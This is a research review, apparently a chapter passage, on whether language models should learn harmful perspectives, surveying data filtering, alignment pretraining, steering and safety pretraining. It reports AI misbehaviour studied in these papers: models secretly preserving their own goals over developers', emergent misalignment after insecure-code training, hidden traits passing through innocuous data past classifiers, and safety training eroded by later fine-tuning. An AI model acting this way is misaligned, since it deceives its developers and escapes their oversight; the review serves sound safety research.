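Representing the perspective is enough to classify the historian's book correctly, provided the model can also distinguish describing from promoting. Answering her question takes more. Without any simulation, the model could list outside pressures that explain part of what happened, such as fear of the police, the chance to take a neighbour's shop, and the example of other people on the street. But some participants also thought they were doing the right thing. Calling them hateful doesn't explain why they thought so, and an answer that does must give their reasons in a form they would have found convincing.

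This is the strongest of the three cases for letting a model simulate a harmful perspective. It requires only a limited simulation, inside an explanation that makes clear who holds the reasons being given.

### Whether the model itself needs the concept

Sentinel points to a gap in the argument. Premise 2 shows that somebody has to understand the harmful perspective, but the model that talks to users might not have to. A developer could train the main model on heavily filtered text and have a separate, better-informed model check its answers, just as a lender can keep race in its audit records and out of its lending model.

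The same arrangement could deal with drift. If a model gradually starts to describe one group less favourably, a tester can detect the change by giving the model pairs of prompts that differ only in the group they mention. This test does not require the model to detect its own drift. GPT-4 failed to find the bias in its own answers, which suggests that developers should not rely on a model to do so.

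A separate checker would not help the historian, however, because blocking a bad answer does not give the main model the understanding to write a good one. The case for teaching the main model about harmful perspectives is therefore stronger when the task is to explain or discuss them than when it is only to detect them.

### A fact about the judged and an outlook of the judge

The most important difference between the two arguments is that a model that learns a racist outlook has learned a way of judging applicants, which it could use to make its own decisions. An applicant's race is a fact about the person the bank is judging, and there is nothing wrong with it.

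A simple scoring rule makes the difference clear:

score = (weight on repayment × chance of repayment) + (weight on race × 1 if the applicant is Black, 0 if not)

Suppose a bank approves scores above 0.5, and a Black applicant has a 90% chance of repaying. A fair lender puts a weight of 1 on repayment and 0 on race, which gives her a score of 0.9. The loan officer from the 1950s puts a weight of −0.5 on race, which lowers her score to 0.4. Telling the fair lender the applicant's race doesn't change her score, because race has a weight of 0. Adopting the officer's outlook changes the weights, so the same applicant is denied the loan.

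Knowing someone's weights is still different from using them. A chess program predicts its opponent's best replies by assuming that the opponent wants to win, but it still chooses moves for its own side. Its programmers built in that separation, often as a change of sign between one player's turn and the next. A language model has no such built-in separation. It learns to predict the officer and his critics with the same network, and post-training then has to keep it from behaving like the officer or anyone who shares his views.

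The argument therefore depends more on premise 4 than the fairness argument does on its counterpart. A bank that worries about misusing race can keep it out of the lending model and still use it for audits, so it does not have to trust the model with it. A developer who wants a model to discuss the officer's outlook with a historian must put that outlook into the same model that acts. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues report that after they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user, it began to argue on unrelated topics that humans should be enslaved. This is one reason for caution, but it does not refute premise 4, because the training taught the model to do something harmful, not merely to understand it.

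"Not much more likely" also has to mean something very strict for a widely used model. Teaching it the perspective reduces harm overall only if

harm prevented by recognition > added chance of acting on the perspective × harm when it does

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has 10 million conversations, that recognising disguised cruelty prevents harm in 500 of them, and that all harms are equally serious. If knowing the harmful perspective leads the model to act on it in one extra conversation per 100,000, it causes harm in 100 conversations, and the knowledge reduces harm overall. At one per 10,000, it causes harm in 1,000, and the knowledge increases harm overall. A test with a few thousand prompts could easily fail to distinguish these rates.

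### Awareness under a constraint

The best reply is that awareness without a constraint is also dangerous when the goal is fairness. The hiring model that received each applicant's group discriminated more than the model that did not, until the firm also required equal chances for qualified applicants from every group.

Wang and colleagues' tests of difference awareness include the same point. They measure whether a model treats groups differently when it should, and whether it does so only when it should. Stanford HAI's *AI's Fairness Problem* illustrates the first with a job as a rabbi, for which a model should not consider Jewish and Christian applicants equally. It would be wrong to treat the same applicants differently when deciding on a loan.

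On this view, premise 4 should be that representing a harmful perspective does not make a model much more likely to act on it, provided the model is under a suitable constraint. The constraint would let the model explain the loan officer's reasoning to a historian but forbid it to use that reasoning on an applicant. This premise is better, and it makes the parallel with fairness closer, because neither argument now includes the claim that knowledge is safe by itself.

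Despite this reply, the constraint is still harder to check in a language model than in the firm's hiring. The firm can set separate cutoffs outside its model and check whether they worked by looking at a list of interviewed applicants. Post-training changes the same network that contains the perspective, and developers can test only some of the situations in which the model might act on it. They also have to decide which conduct counts as acting on it, and people disagree about that even for a single sentence about asylum.

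## What happens when harmful material is removed from training data

If premise 1 is right, a harmful perspective will survive filtering because the remaining text still encodes it. If premise 2 is right, a model that does lose the concept will fail to recognise it. Researchers have tested both predictions by training models from scratch on filtered text, though they have usually filtered out something other than a moral perspective. They have found that filtering can keep a model from learning technical facts, such as those about dangerous viruses, but is less reliable at preventing dispositions, such as a tendency to write insults.

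### Technical knowledge

For *Deep Ignorance*, researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. Each was trained on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The researchers built the filter by having another model list key terms from about 24,000 documents on risky biology. The stricter version removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, which was about 8% of the pretraining documents. A milder version used a classifier late in training to keep harmless documents that the word list had flagged.

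The researchers then tested the models on harmless facts related to biological weapons. The standard test has four options per question, and anyone who always picks the longest answer scores 46%. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never saw the options together. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no decline in unrelated abilities, such as general knowledge and common sense.

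The filtered models also resisted relearning the missing material for up to 10,000 steps when the researchers trained them on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed. This was over ten times longer than models protected only by post-training. One of those post-training methods, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's activations when it processes dangerous biology. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid that protection but had no such effect on the filtered models.

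But the filtered models could use the missing knowledge when someone supplied it, and they did well on questions about biology papers if the prompt included the paper's abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both further training and a supplied abstract. Similarly, filtering racist pamphlets out of the training data would not necessarily stop a model from writing another page of one that a user pasted in.

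Anthropic's results were more modest. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed documents with harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on a test of related knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing would score 25%, the model lost about a third of its advantage over chance:

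(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

Its scores on harmless subjects, including ordinary chemistry and biology, did not fall significantly.

Chen and colleagues also found that a filter that does well in testing can perform badly on real training data. Their most accurate classifier was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which judged documents against written rules, but they measured its accuracy on documents written by versions of the same model. When they used it to double-check what a classifier that used less compute had flagged in real training data, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered text.

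These experiments count against premise 1 where specialised facts are concerned.

### Recognising a subject without knowing it

Premise 2 is also weak for technical subjects. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medicine from the training data as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They compared dropping whole documents with dropping individual tokens. Dropping tokens would remove a phrase about food poisoning from an article about farming but keep the rest. Their largest filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

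A probe could still distinguish medical tokens from others almost as well in the filtered models as in an unfiltered one, and the difference shrank as the models grew. Rathi and Radford then trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model trained without medical tokens refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of other questions. Dropping whole documents worked badly, because the resulting model refused ordinary questions nearly as often as health questions.

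Rathi and Radford think the task was easy because the model only had to separate familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. If a model has never learned from the word "catheter", the word itself is a clue. Toxic text lacks this clue because the model has seen most of its words in harmless sentences. The filtered models also struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease, which fits this explanation because both subjects were unfamiliar.

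Like toxic text, a disguised moral perspective can be expressed entirely in common words. A model could not use unfamiliar vocabulary to recognise a groomer who asks a child "How old are you?" or a newspaper that leaves out a population figure.

In an older experiment, reported in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on differently selected text. For some models, they removed documents that an automatic tool scored above a cutoff for insults, threats, obscenity and hostility towards groups. Models trained on more heavily filtered text wrote less toxic text but were also worse at identifying toxic text, even though the researchers trained every model on labelled examples of it before testing.

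Losing training data does not seem to explain the weaker detection. When Longpre and colleagues instead removed the *least* toxic documents, the resulting model was the best at detection on every dataset. A filter for low-quality writing also improved detection, even when it removed more than half of the data.

The effect may have been fairly small, though. In a related test, the researchers left out books, which contained more toxic language than their other sources. Detection scores fell by about 1% and measures of toxic writing by about 6%. According to Premise 2, a model without the concept *cannot* recognise a harmful perspective, whereas these models were slightly worse at recognising toxic text. None of them was wholly ignorant of toxic text, however, because the filters were imperfect and the labelled examples taught the models some of what they had missed.

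### Why dispositions may be harder to remove

*Deep Ignorance* also examined whether filtering helps against other kinds of harm, using models that Maini and colleagues had trained on text filtered for harmful content in general. These models were not consistently harder to retrain for harmful purposes than unfiltered ones, and a prompt containing several examples of bad behaviour could still lead them to copy it.

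*Deep Ignorance* suggests that this is because knowledge and dispositions depend on training data in different ways. A scientific fact is precise, and a model can learn it only from a small share of documents. A disposition such as toxicity or willingness to help with a harmful request does not require precise knowledge, since anyone who can write a sentence can write an insult. The paper presents this explanation as speculation, and the models it compares differed in much more than the kind of material removed.

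A moral perspective contains both specific beliefs and general attitudes. A racist might believe a particular theory about skull sizes, which few documents explain, and also feel contempt for the people he judges, which he could express in any words. If the hypothesis is right, a filter might remove the theory and leave the contempt, which is what advocates of awareness worry about most.

### Filtering out talk of AI

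The most detailed experiment on removing a disposition concerns AI systems themselves. Stories, news and research papers often describe AIs that deceive people or resist being switched off. A model told that it is an AI might use these descriptions as a guide to its own behaviour. Chen and colleagues had suggested that removing research on such behaviour could make models less inclined to behave that way.

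Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters:

- The **unfiltered** version read ordinary web text.
- The **filtered** version read the same kind of text without most discussion of AI. The filter removed documents that mentioned AI companies, language models or fictional villains such as HAL 9000, and documents that combined a word like "robot" with one like "kills". It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data.
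- The **misalignment** version read unfiltered text plus artificial documents in which AIs behaved badly, which made up about 1% of its training data.
- The **alignment** version read unfiltered text plus about as many artificial documents in which AIs behaved well.

The researchers tested the models on 4,174 questions with two options each. In one, an AI is designing its successor and must choose whether to make it follow the developers' goals or secretly preserve the AI's own. A choice is misaligned if it puts the AI's own aims ahead of what its developers want. The researchers based 2,671 of the questions on articles and podcasts about AI safety, and wrote the artificial documents to match them. They based the other 1,503 on textbooks and wrote no matching documents for those.

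The table shows how often each model made the misaligned choice on the 2,671 questions. The last column gives results with a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless. The fourth row covers an additional model that received the bad examples only in the last 1% of its training before post-training.

| Training data | Base model | After post-training | After post-training, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
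| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 30.8% | 27.7% |
| Bad examples throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% | 20.9% |
| Bad examples at the end only | 73.5% | 45.7% | 42.6% |
| Good examples throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |

Filtering lowered the base model's rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 31%. This is evidence against a strong version of premise 1, in which the remaining text would have taught the model the same disposition. But post-training improved the unfiltered model and left the filtered one almost unchanged, narrowing the gap to about four percentage points. The gap after post-training was similar on the textbook questions (29.2% versus 24.6%).

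Although the filtered base model was better behaved in some other ways, it chose more answers associated with manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy on a personality test than the unfiltered model did. Tice and colleagues think this is because it had a poor understanding of how an AI should behave, so its answers were closer to random. Its training data contained little about AIs of any kind, including good ones.

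### Bad examples and the order of training

The bad examples had a more surprising effect. Spreading them throughout training made the base model worse, but after post-training it made fewer misaligned choices than either the unfiltered or the filtered model. The same was true on the textbook questions, where it made misaligned choices 19.0% of the time. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for post-training to target, an idea Li and colleagues proposed for toxic text.

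Exposure to bad examples did not help when it came late. The model that read them only at the end was much worse than the unfiltered model, even after the same post-training. If knowing about bad behaviour were enough to make it correctable, this model should have improved too. But it also read far fewer bad examples, about 500 million tokens compared with about 5.5 billion for the unfiltered model, so the order of training may not be the whole explanation.

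Tice and colleagues cannot fully explain these patterns. In one stage of training, the model given bad examples throughout became less misaligned while still being trained on new ones. Training was also too expensive to repeat with different random starting points, so some of the smaller differences between models could be due to chance.

### Examples of rejecting the bad option

The good examples had by far the largest effect. They reduced misaligned choices to 9% in the base model, and most of this advantage remained after post-training. Adding the filter made little further difference, as the post-trained model made the misaligned choice 15.6% of the time with both and 13.2% with good examples alone.

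Tice and colleagues note that the good examples often describe an AI that considers the misaligned option and then rejects it. The documents also explain why the AI rejects it. The filtered model, by contrast, had read almost nothing about AIs in high-stakes situations. The best results therefore came from a model that had read about the harmful option together with reasons not to take it. This resembles how the hiring firm combines awareness with a constraint.

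However, the experiment does not show that describing the rejected option caused the improvement. To find out, researchers would have to compare these documents with similar ones in which the AI behaves well without considering an alternative. The nearest comparison used fiction, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten to give the characters a happy and steadfast AI companion. These stories were much less effective, but they were also longer, had lower stakes and contained a lot of plot unrelated to AI.

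The documents also covered the same situations as most of the test questions, so the model might have learned the expected answers. There is some evidence against this, because the base model's misaligned choices also fell from 40% to 6% on the textbook questions, which had no matching documents. But the same model wrote both sets of questions, in the same format. Anthropic found that training Claude on ethical dilemmas similar to a test of misaligned behaviour improved its score on that test without improving separate measures of alignment.

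The tests were simple in another way, because the models only had to choose between two written options. That is easier than behaving well over a long task with access to email or a company's files, and models of this size cannot manage such tasks. The post-training was basic by current standards, and its safety examples mostly concerned dangerous or toxic requests from users, not deception by the AI. The good examples also did not protect against emergent misalignment.

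The biggest difficulty for the wider argument is that these documents taught the model what to expect of *an AI*, and the test prompts told the model that it was one. A racist's memoir describes someone else, so the model has less reason to treat the racist as an example of how it should behave. Removing such memoirs might therefore do less to improve the model's conduct than removing documents about AI, and more to limit its understanding of other people.

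### What filters remove by accident

Filtering can make a model worse at other tasks even when it achieves its aim. In Longpre and colleagues' experiments, the strictest toxicity filter removed 39% of the training data and lowered performance on general question answering by 2.7% on average. Some of this loss may have come simply from training on less text.

Filters can also remove more text about some groups of people than about others. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) tested seven filters on web pages that mentioned people with Wikipedia entries. It sorted these people by gender and by whether they were Western or "post-colonial", a category that included people from former colonies and minorities such as African Americans. The figures below come from the 2025 version of the paper, which later appeared at the AI conference AAAI.

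| Share of mentions removed | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of mostly sexual words | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| List of hate terms | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Profanity classifier | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |

The first filter removed mentions of women nearly twice as often as mentions of men. Pornographic actors were the most affected occupation among Western women, so part of the difference came from the filter working as intended. The hate list is harder to defend because its most frequent matches included "slave" and "married to", which are common in histories and biographies. Deleting every sentence about slavery would remove much of what a model needs to understand the people who defended slavery.

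The filters also differed in what they flagged as harmful. Of the sentences that one classifier flagged as hate speech, the profanity classifier flagged only 36%. A filter meant to select good writing, by keeping pages that resembled Wikipedia, kept about nine in ten of the sentences that other filters had flagged, so filters of this kind are no substitute for the others. In the published version, Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filters reduce harmful content but leave vulnerable groups more underrepresented in the training data.

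Most of these losses are small as a share of all mentions. Stranisci and Hardmeier also did not train models on the filtered text, so they could not measure any effect on model behaviour, and they counted only people famous enough for Wikipedia, most of whom were Western men. Even so, a developer who wants a model to recognise contempt for women has a reason to check whether the filter is also removing text about what women have done.

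### Traits that leave no visible trace

The filters described so far look for particular words or meanings, but a model can pick up some traits from data that contains neither. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025) with two language models, a teacher and a student. The researchers told the teacher that it was obsessed with cats, then had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They trained the student on these numbers, which never mentioned cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes chose cats, with answers such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

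The Decoder reported that a teacher model can pass on misalignment in the same way, and that AI classifiers did not reliably detect the hidden signal. This is an extreme form of redundant encoding. A bank that studies its records can see that postcode correlates with race, but a person who reads the teacher's numbers has no obvious reason to suspect anything.

The finding applies most directly to data that one model writes for another. Such data has become common. Tice and colleagues, for example, used six models to write their artificial documents. It is less clear that human writing could carry a moral perspective so invisibly. The effect may also depend on how researchers train the student. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of further training that takes less computing power and adjusts a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. If that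 is correct, the effect may not occur in pretraining, where developers adjust all of a model's weights.

*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) found that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. Developers who filter their data therefore still have to test the finished model.

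## Whether exposure to harmful material makes it easier to suppress

According to premise 3, a model that represents a harmful perspective distinctly can detect and suppress it. If that is true, developers might get a better-behaved model by training it on more harmful text and then correcting it. Li and colleagues tried this with toxic language. They added posts from the forum 4chan to a small model's training data. This made the model more toxic at first, but after correction it was less toxic than a model trained on clean text.

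### Entangled concepts

Steering works best when the direction a researcher adds or subtracts represents a single concept. Models usually have to represent more concepts than their activations have dimensions, so some directions overlap. If the direction for toxicity overlaps with the one for informal speech, subtracting toxicity will also make the model sound more formal.

Li and colleagues define a concept's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other concept:

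entanglement of concept *i* = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| for any other concept *j*

Each direction v has length 1, so vᵢ · vⱼ is the cosine of the angle between vᵢ and vⱼ. The result is 0 if concept *i* is at right angles to every other concept and 1 if it lies on the same line as one of them. The formula ignores the sign because opposite directions also interfere, as subtracting one adds the other.

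For example, suppose a model must fit three concepts into two dimensions. If their directions are at 0°, 60° and 120°, each has an entanglement of cos 60° = 0.5. If they are at 0°, 20° and 100°, the first two have an entanglement of 0.94 and the third has only 0.17, so a researcher could steer the third concept with little effect on the others.

Li and colleagues suspected that a concept that is rare in the training data becomes heavily entangled with more common ones. They tested this on a tiny model that had to learn 12 patterns with only four dimensions. The patterns came from three sources, and they varied how much data one source supplied. Patterns from that source were highly entangled when its data were scarce, but their entanglement fell sharply as the data increased, approaching the other patterns' level of about 0.8.

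### Training on 4chan

The researchers then trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on filtered web text from C4 plus text from 4chan. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five points. Every version received the same amount of clean text, so differences between versions could not be due to having less of it. They trained each version twice.

Li and colleagues trained probes on these larger models instead of measuring entanglement. Each probe used the activations of one attention head, a component that draws on information from earlier in the text, to distinguish toxic from harmless text. The probes were on average about one percentage point more accurate in the model with 25% 4chan than in the clean model. This difference is small, but the model with 4chan also had more heads with especially high accuracy, which matters because the researchers steered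 only the 30 best heads.

The table compares the clean model with the one trained on data that was 10% 4chan. The models continued prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of harmless and hateful statements about 13 groups of people. Perspective API, an automated tool, scored the continuations for toxicity from 0 to 100. Loss measures how badly a model predicts ordinary web text, so an increase in loss shows how much the correction worsened those predictions.

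| Correction | Clean: toxicity | Clean: loss | 10% 4chan: toxicity | 10% 4chan: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |

Without correction, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the clean model. Weak steering lowered its toxicity score by 33 points and the clean model's by 5. A simple request for respectful text was enough to make the 4chan model less toxic than the clean one.

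### Comparing models at the same cost

Comparing the models at the same steering strength exaggerates the benefit, because medium and strong steering did more damage to the model trained on 4chan. Strong steering raised its loss from 2.62 to 3.23, so it typically gave the correct next token a little over half the previous probability (e^−0.61 ≈ 0.54). It is fairer to compare medium steering of this model with strong steering of the clean one, since their losses are about the same. The model trained on 4chan was still much less toxic, with a toxicity of 8.2 at a loss of 2.85, against 19.8 at 2.88.

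The same comparison shows no such advantage on Real Toxicity Prompts, a set of unfinished sentences that tend to draw toxic continuations. At the two matched settings, the model trained on 4chan scored 14.3 and the clean model 13.3. Exposure did help when the steering was lighter. The model trained on 4chan got down to 20.1 at a loss of 2.65, while the clean model got down to 20.4 at a higher loss of 2.72. The researchers had trained their probes on ToxiGen, which may partly explain the better results there.

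They also attacked the models with an automated method that searches for text that makes a model comply with harmful requests. With strong steering, the attack succeeded on 46% of requests to the clean model and 38.5% of requests to the model trained on 4chan. With only 200 requests, that difference could be due to chance.

### Why the benefit varied

When the share of 4chan rose above 10%, the steered models became more toxic again, though they remained less toxic than the steered clean model. Li and colleagues don't identify the cause. The experiment with the tiny model suggests one possibility. Extra data may stop helping once toxicity is about as distinct as other concepts, while continuing to make the uncorrected model more toxic. Both affect the final result:

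toxicity after correction = toxicity before correction × (1 − share removed)

Weak steering removed 12% of the clean model's toxicity and 67% of the toxicity of the model trained on 10% 4chan. If the share removed stops rising, any further increase in starting toxicity makes the steered model more toxic. With one kind of post-training, the ToxiGen score was lowest at 15% 4chan rather than 10%, and the optimum might be different for a larger model.

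The kind of post-training mattered too. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example answers, while preference training uses pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. The table shows ToxiGen scores after each.

| Post-training | Clean | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |

Li and colleagues don't explain this difference either. Preference training may benefit more because it contrasts a better answer with a worse one, which lets it build on any distinction the model has already learned. Supervised fine-tuning only shows the model what to imitate. But the small advantage after fine-tuning is somewhat misleading, because the model trained on 4chan started out more toxic. Fine-tuning reduced its toxicity score by about 12 points and the clean model's by only 2.

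### From toxic language to a moral outlook

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) uses a common definition of toxicity, which begins "a rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment". People can express a harmful moral perspective in a polite, respectful and reasonable tone. The loan officer from the 1950s could write a polite memo explaining why he refuses Black families, and an automated tool might give it a low toxicity score. Steering might also remove the insults from a model's answers but leave the same perspective on who deserves a loan.

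The model's concept of toxicity may also be wrong. Li and colleagues listed the 50 tokens closest to the toxicity direction in two of their models. The list for the model trained on 25% 4chan data included "stupid", but also "Jew" and "Jews", and the clean model's list included "Gay". Steering a model away from such a direction might make it avoid mentioning people who are often insulted, much as some data filters remove text about them.

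The models were also small and trained on at most 26 billion tokens. Later experiments have tested related ideas with more data, but usually with harmful text that the researchers had labelled or rewritten. Tice and colleagues got a similar result with examples of badly behaved AIs. Their experiment came closer to testing a disposition than a style of language.

Even for toxic language, preventing the problem may be better than correcting it later. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) identifies the training tokens that contribute most to toxic output and suppresses their influence during training. It reports up to three times less toxicity than preference training and another standard correction method. That is good for a developer who only wants polite output, but premise 3 also concerns whether the model can recognise what it avoids.

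Some developers still remove certain kinds of text before pretraining. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developer removed sexual and other "not safe for work" content. The developer then trained a separate version on safety data and used it as one of two teachers for the final model.

### Labelling harmful text

Li and colleagues mixed 4chan text into the training data without labeling the toxic text. Another approach keeps harmful text but labels it, which is closer to fairness through awareness in the later sense, because the developer records the sensitive attribute and then decides how the model should use it.

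Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, scored every training sample for toxicity with Perspective API. In their more successful method, they put a sentence such as "This is a toxic post" before most of the toxic samples and a corresponding sentence before most of the clearly harmless ones. They then began each prompt to the trained model with the sentence used for harmless samples.

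The experiments used models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, and each model continued every prompt 25 times. Labelling reduced the probability of at least one toxic continuation by 61% compared with ordinary training. Filtering, which replaced the most toxic 4% of the samples with harmless ones, reduced it by 17%. Most of the benefit of labelling depended on including the label in the prompt. The models trained on labelled data were also slightly better at detecting offensive text.

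Korbak and colleagues labelled individual sentences as good or bad with special markers. The model learned to predict what tends to follow each marker, and the researchers asked it for text that follows the good one. In a model with 124 million parameters, the average toxicity score fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011, the lowest of any method they tried, including filtering. Labelling from the start also worked better than training a model normally and adding the labels later. (Inoculation prompting, a more recent technique, uses a similar idea during later training.)

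In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) point out a weakness of labelled training. Although the label makes harmful text easier to avoid, the model still learns to write it, and someone who controls the model's input may be able to use the label to request it. This is especially easy when the model's weights are public.

### Rewriting and refusing

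Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, combined labels with several other changes to the training data. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on a corpus of 600 billion tokens, far more than Li and colleagues used. They scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and treated it in four ways:

1. They rewrote moderately harmful text so that it explained the harm.
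2. They turned the most harmful text into conversations in which someone refuses a harmful request.
3. They turned those conversations into educational articles about why the conduct was wrong.
4. They inserted a warning tag at random points in harmful text.

The tag is also useful when the model generates text. At each step, SafeBeam keeps several possible continuations and discards the half that the model rates most likely to lead to a warning tag. The model's ability to recognize harmful text therefore helps to suppress it, as premise 3 predicts.

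The researchers measured how often the models complied with harmful requests before post-training, after post-training that included safety examples, and after further training on ordinary maths problems. This further training can accidentally undo safety training.

| Training | Base model | After post-training | After maths training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | 44.1% | 1.6% | 38.8% |
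| Changed training data | 28.8% | 0.7% | 23.0% |
| Changed data, tags and SafeBeam | 11.6% | 0.0% | 8.3% |

All three models looked safe after post-training, and the differences reappeared only after the maths training. A developer who tested the models only after post-training would see almost no benefit from changing the pretraining data. Adding the tags only during post-training left a failure rate of about 30% after the maths training, so learning them early mattered.

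Maini and colleagues also trained a model on only the safest text. After the same post-training and maths training, it complied with 43.8% of harmful requests, compared with 38.8% for the model trained on all the text. They attribute the higher rate to a lack of exposure to unsafe patterns. This result is some of the best evidence for premise 3 outside toxic language, but the safest text may also have lacked much other useful information.

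Adding the rewritten text to the safe text reduced the rate to 33.6%, adding refusals reduced it to 25.1%, and adding the educational articles reduced it to 23.0%. These additions exposed the model to harmful subjects and showed it how to respond to them. The experiment therefore supports combining exposure with guidance, but provides less evidence about exposure alone.

### What rewriting can lose

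One of the rewritten pages was about a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Duluth, Minnesota. In the new version, a child asks about the picture, and a parent explains that lynchings often had to do with racism and that some people back then did not believe in treating everyone as equals. This teaches a model that lynching was wrong, but very little about why people bought such postcards as souvenirs and apparently saw nothing wrong with them. A model that learned about lynching only from such conversations might refuse a racist's request but have little to tell a historian who asks how ordinary people came to take part.

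Rewriting has had mixed results on other measures too. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) used a language model to rewrite toxic passages while preserving their meaning. Training GPT2-XL, an older model, on the rewritten text reduced its probability of producing toxic text from 0.42 to 0.18. But *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* found that rewriting toxic sentences reduced social bias surprisingly little compared with deleting them. The paper suggests that the rewriting model may have added its own biases to the text. Deleting toxic sentences also reduced bias more than deleting the same number of harmless ones.

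### When exposure should begin

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found that the training schedule that produced the most distinct representation also produced the safest model, but only for some uses of the model. This suggests that a distinct representation is not enough for suppression.

They used the same kind of model and rewritten data as Maini and colleagues, but trained some models on only safe text at first. They introduced the rewritten text, refusals and tags at the start of training, after 20% of it, after 60%, or never. Introducing them at the start separated safe and harmful text most clearly in the models' activations. It also produced the safest text under SafeBeam in most tests, because SafeBeam relies on how well the model can predict the warning tag.

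With ordinary text generation, the models were safer if they first received the new material after 20% or 60% of training. The base model that never received it was the least safe. Sam and colleagues hypothesize that a model may benefit from learning general language and facts first, and that very early safety training could teach it shallow rules. The models that started later also received less of the new material, although safety did not consistently rise or fall with the amount.

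The results count against a simple version of premise 3. A model can distinguish harmful text very clearly without using that distinction when it writes. SafeBeam forces the model to use it, much as the hiring firm needed a rule about equal chances to make good use of its knowledge of applicants' groups. A drawback of SafeBeam is that models that received the tags early refused somewhat more harmless requests.

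Late exposure to the right kind of text can also help. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) trained models on either safety-related text or ordinary web text at the end of pretraining, then gave them the same post-training. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the paper's measure of how far refusals had eroded was 7.2 with the safety text and 11.8 with the web text. Tice and colleagues' late examples had the opposite effect, so the content of late training evidently matters as well as its timing.

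### Learning to read harmful text without writing it

Each of these methods either trains a model to write harmful text or replaces the text with something milder. Wang and colleagues tried to avoid both. Their method keeps toxic tokens in the model's input but, unlike ordinary pretraining, doesn't reward the model for predicting them. One version leaves these tokens out of the training objective, and another penalises the model for giving them a high probability.

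A model that isn't trained to predict harmful words still has to predict the harmless words around them. If someone posts an insult and another person replies "What a cruel thing to say", understanding the insult makes the reply easier to predict. The model can therefore learn what an insult is without being trained to write one.

The researchers trained a nearly finished Olmo-1B on about four billion more tokens, roughly 5% of which came from Reddit posts that had failed a toxicity filter. Ordinary training on these posts improved the model's recognition of toxic comments but also made it more toxic. Both versions of the new method improved recognition even more, with little or no increase in toxicity. Training on only the harmless sentences from Reddit did not improve recognition. These results support Li and colleagues' claim that exposure to toxic text helps a model to recognise it, and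 suggest that a model can benefit without learning to produce such text.

The method reduced accuracy in a second experiment, in which Wang and colleagues taught a model facts about fictional authors while hiding the authors' names from the training objective. Compared with ordinary training, the share of answers containing a name fell from 34.3% to 4.1%, but the share of fully correct answers also fell, from 28.2% to 20.8%.

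The results depend on how much text the developer excludes from the training objective. Rathi and Radford excluded all medical tokens for one model, which then scored close to chance on medical exams even though it had seen those tokens during training. Wang and colleagues' model could learn facts about the authors because only their names were excluded. Similarly, if a developer excludes only the slurs in a racist argument, the model still learns to write the rest of it. If the developer excludes the whole argument, the model may learn to recognise it but be unable to explain it.

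## When modelling a harmful perspective becomes acting on it

According to premise 4, representing a harmful perspective does not make a model much more likely to act on it. The main evidence against this is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in many unrelated situations. The training seems to strengthen a character that the model could already simulate.

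### Training on insecure code

In the insecure-code experiment, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for Python help, each answered with code that contained an unrequested security flaw. Afterwards, the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

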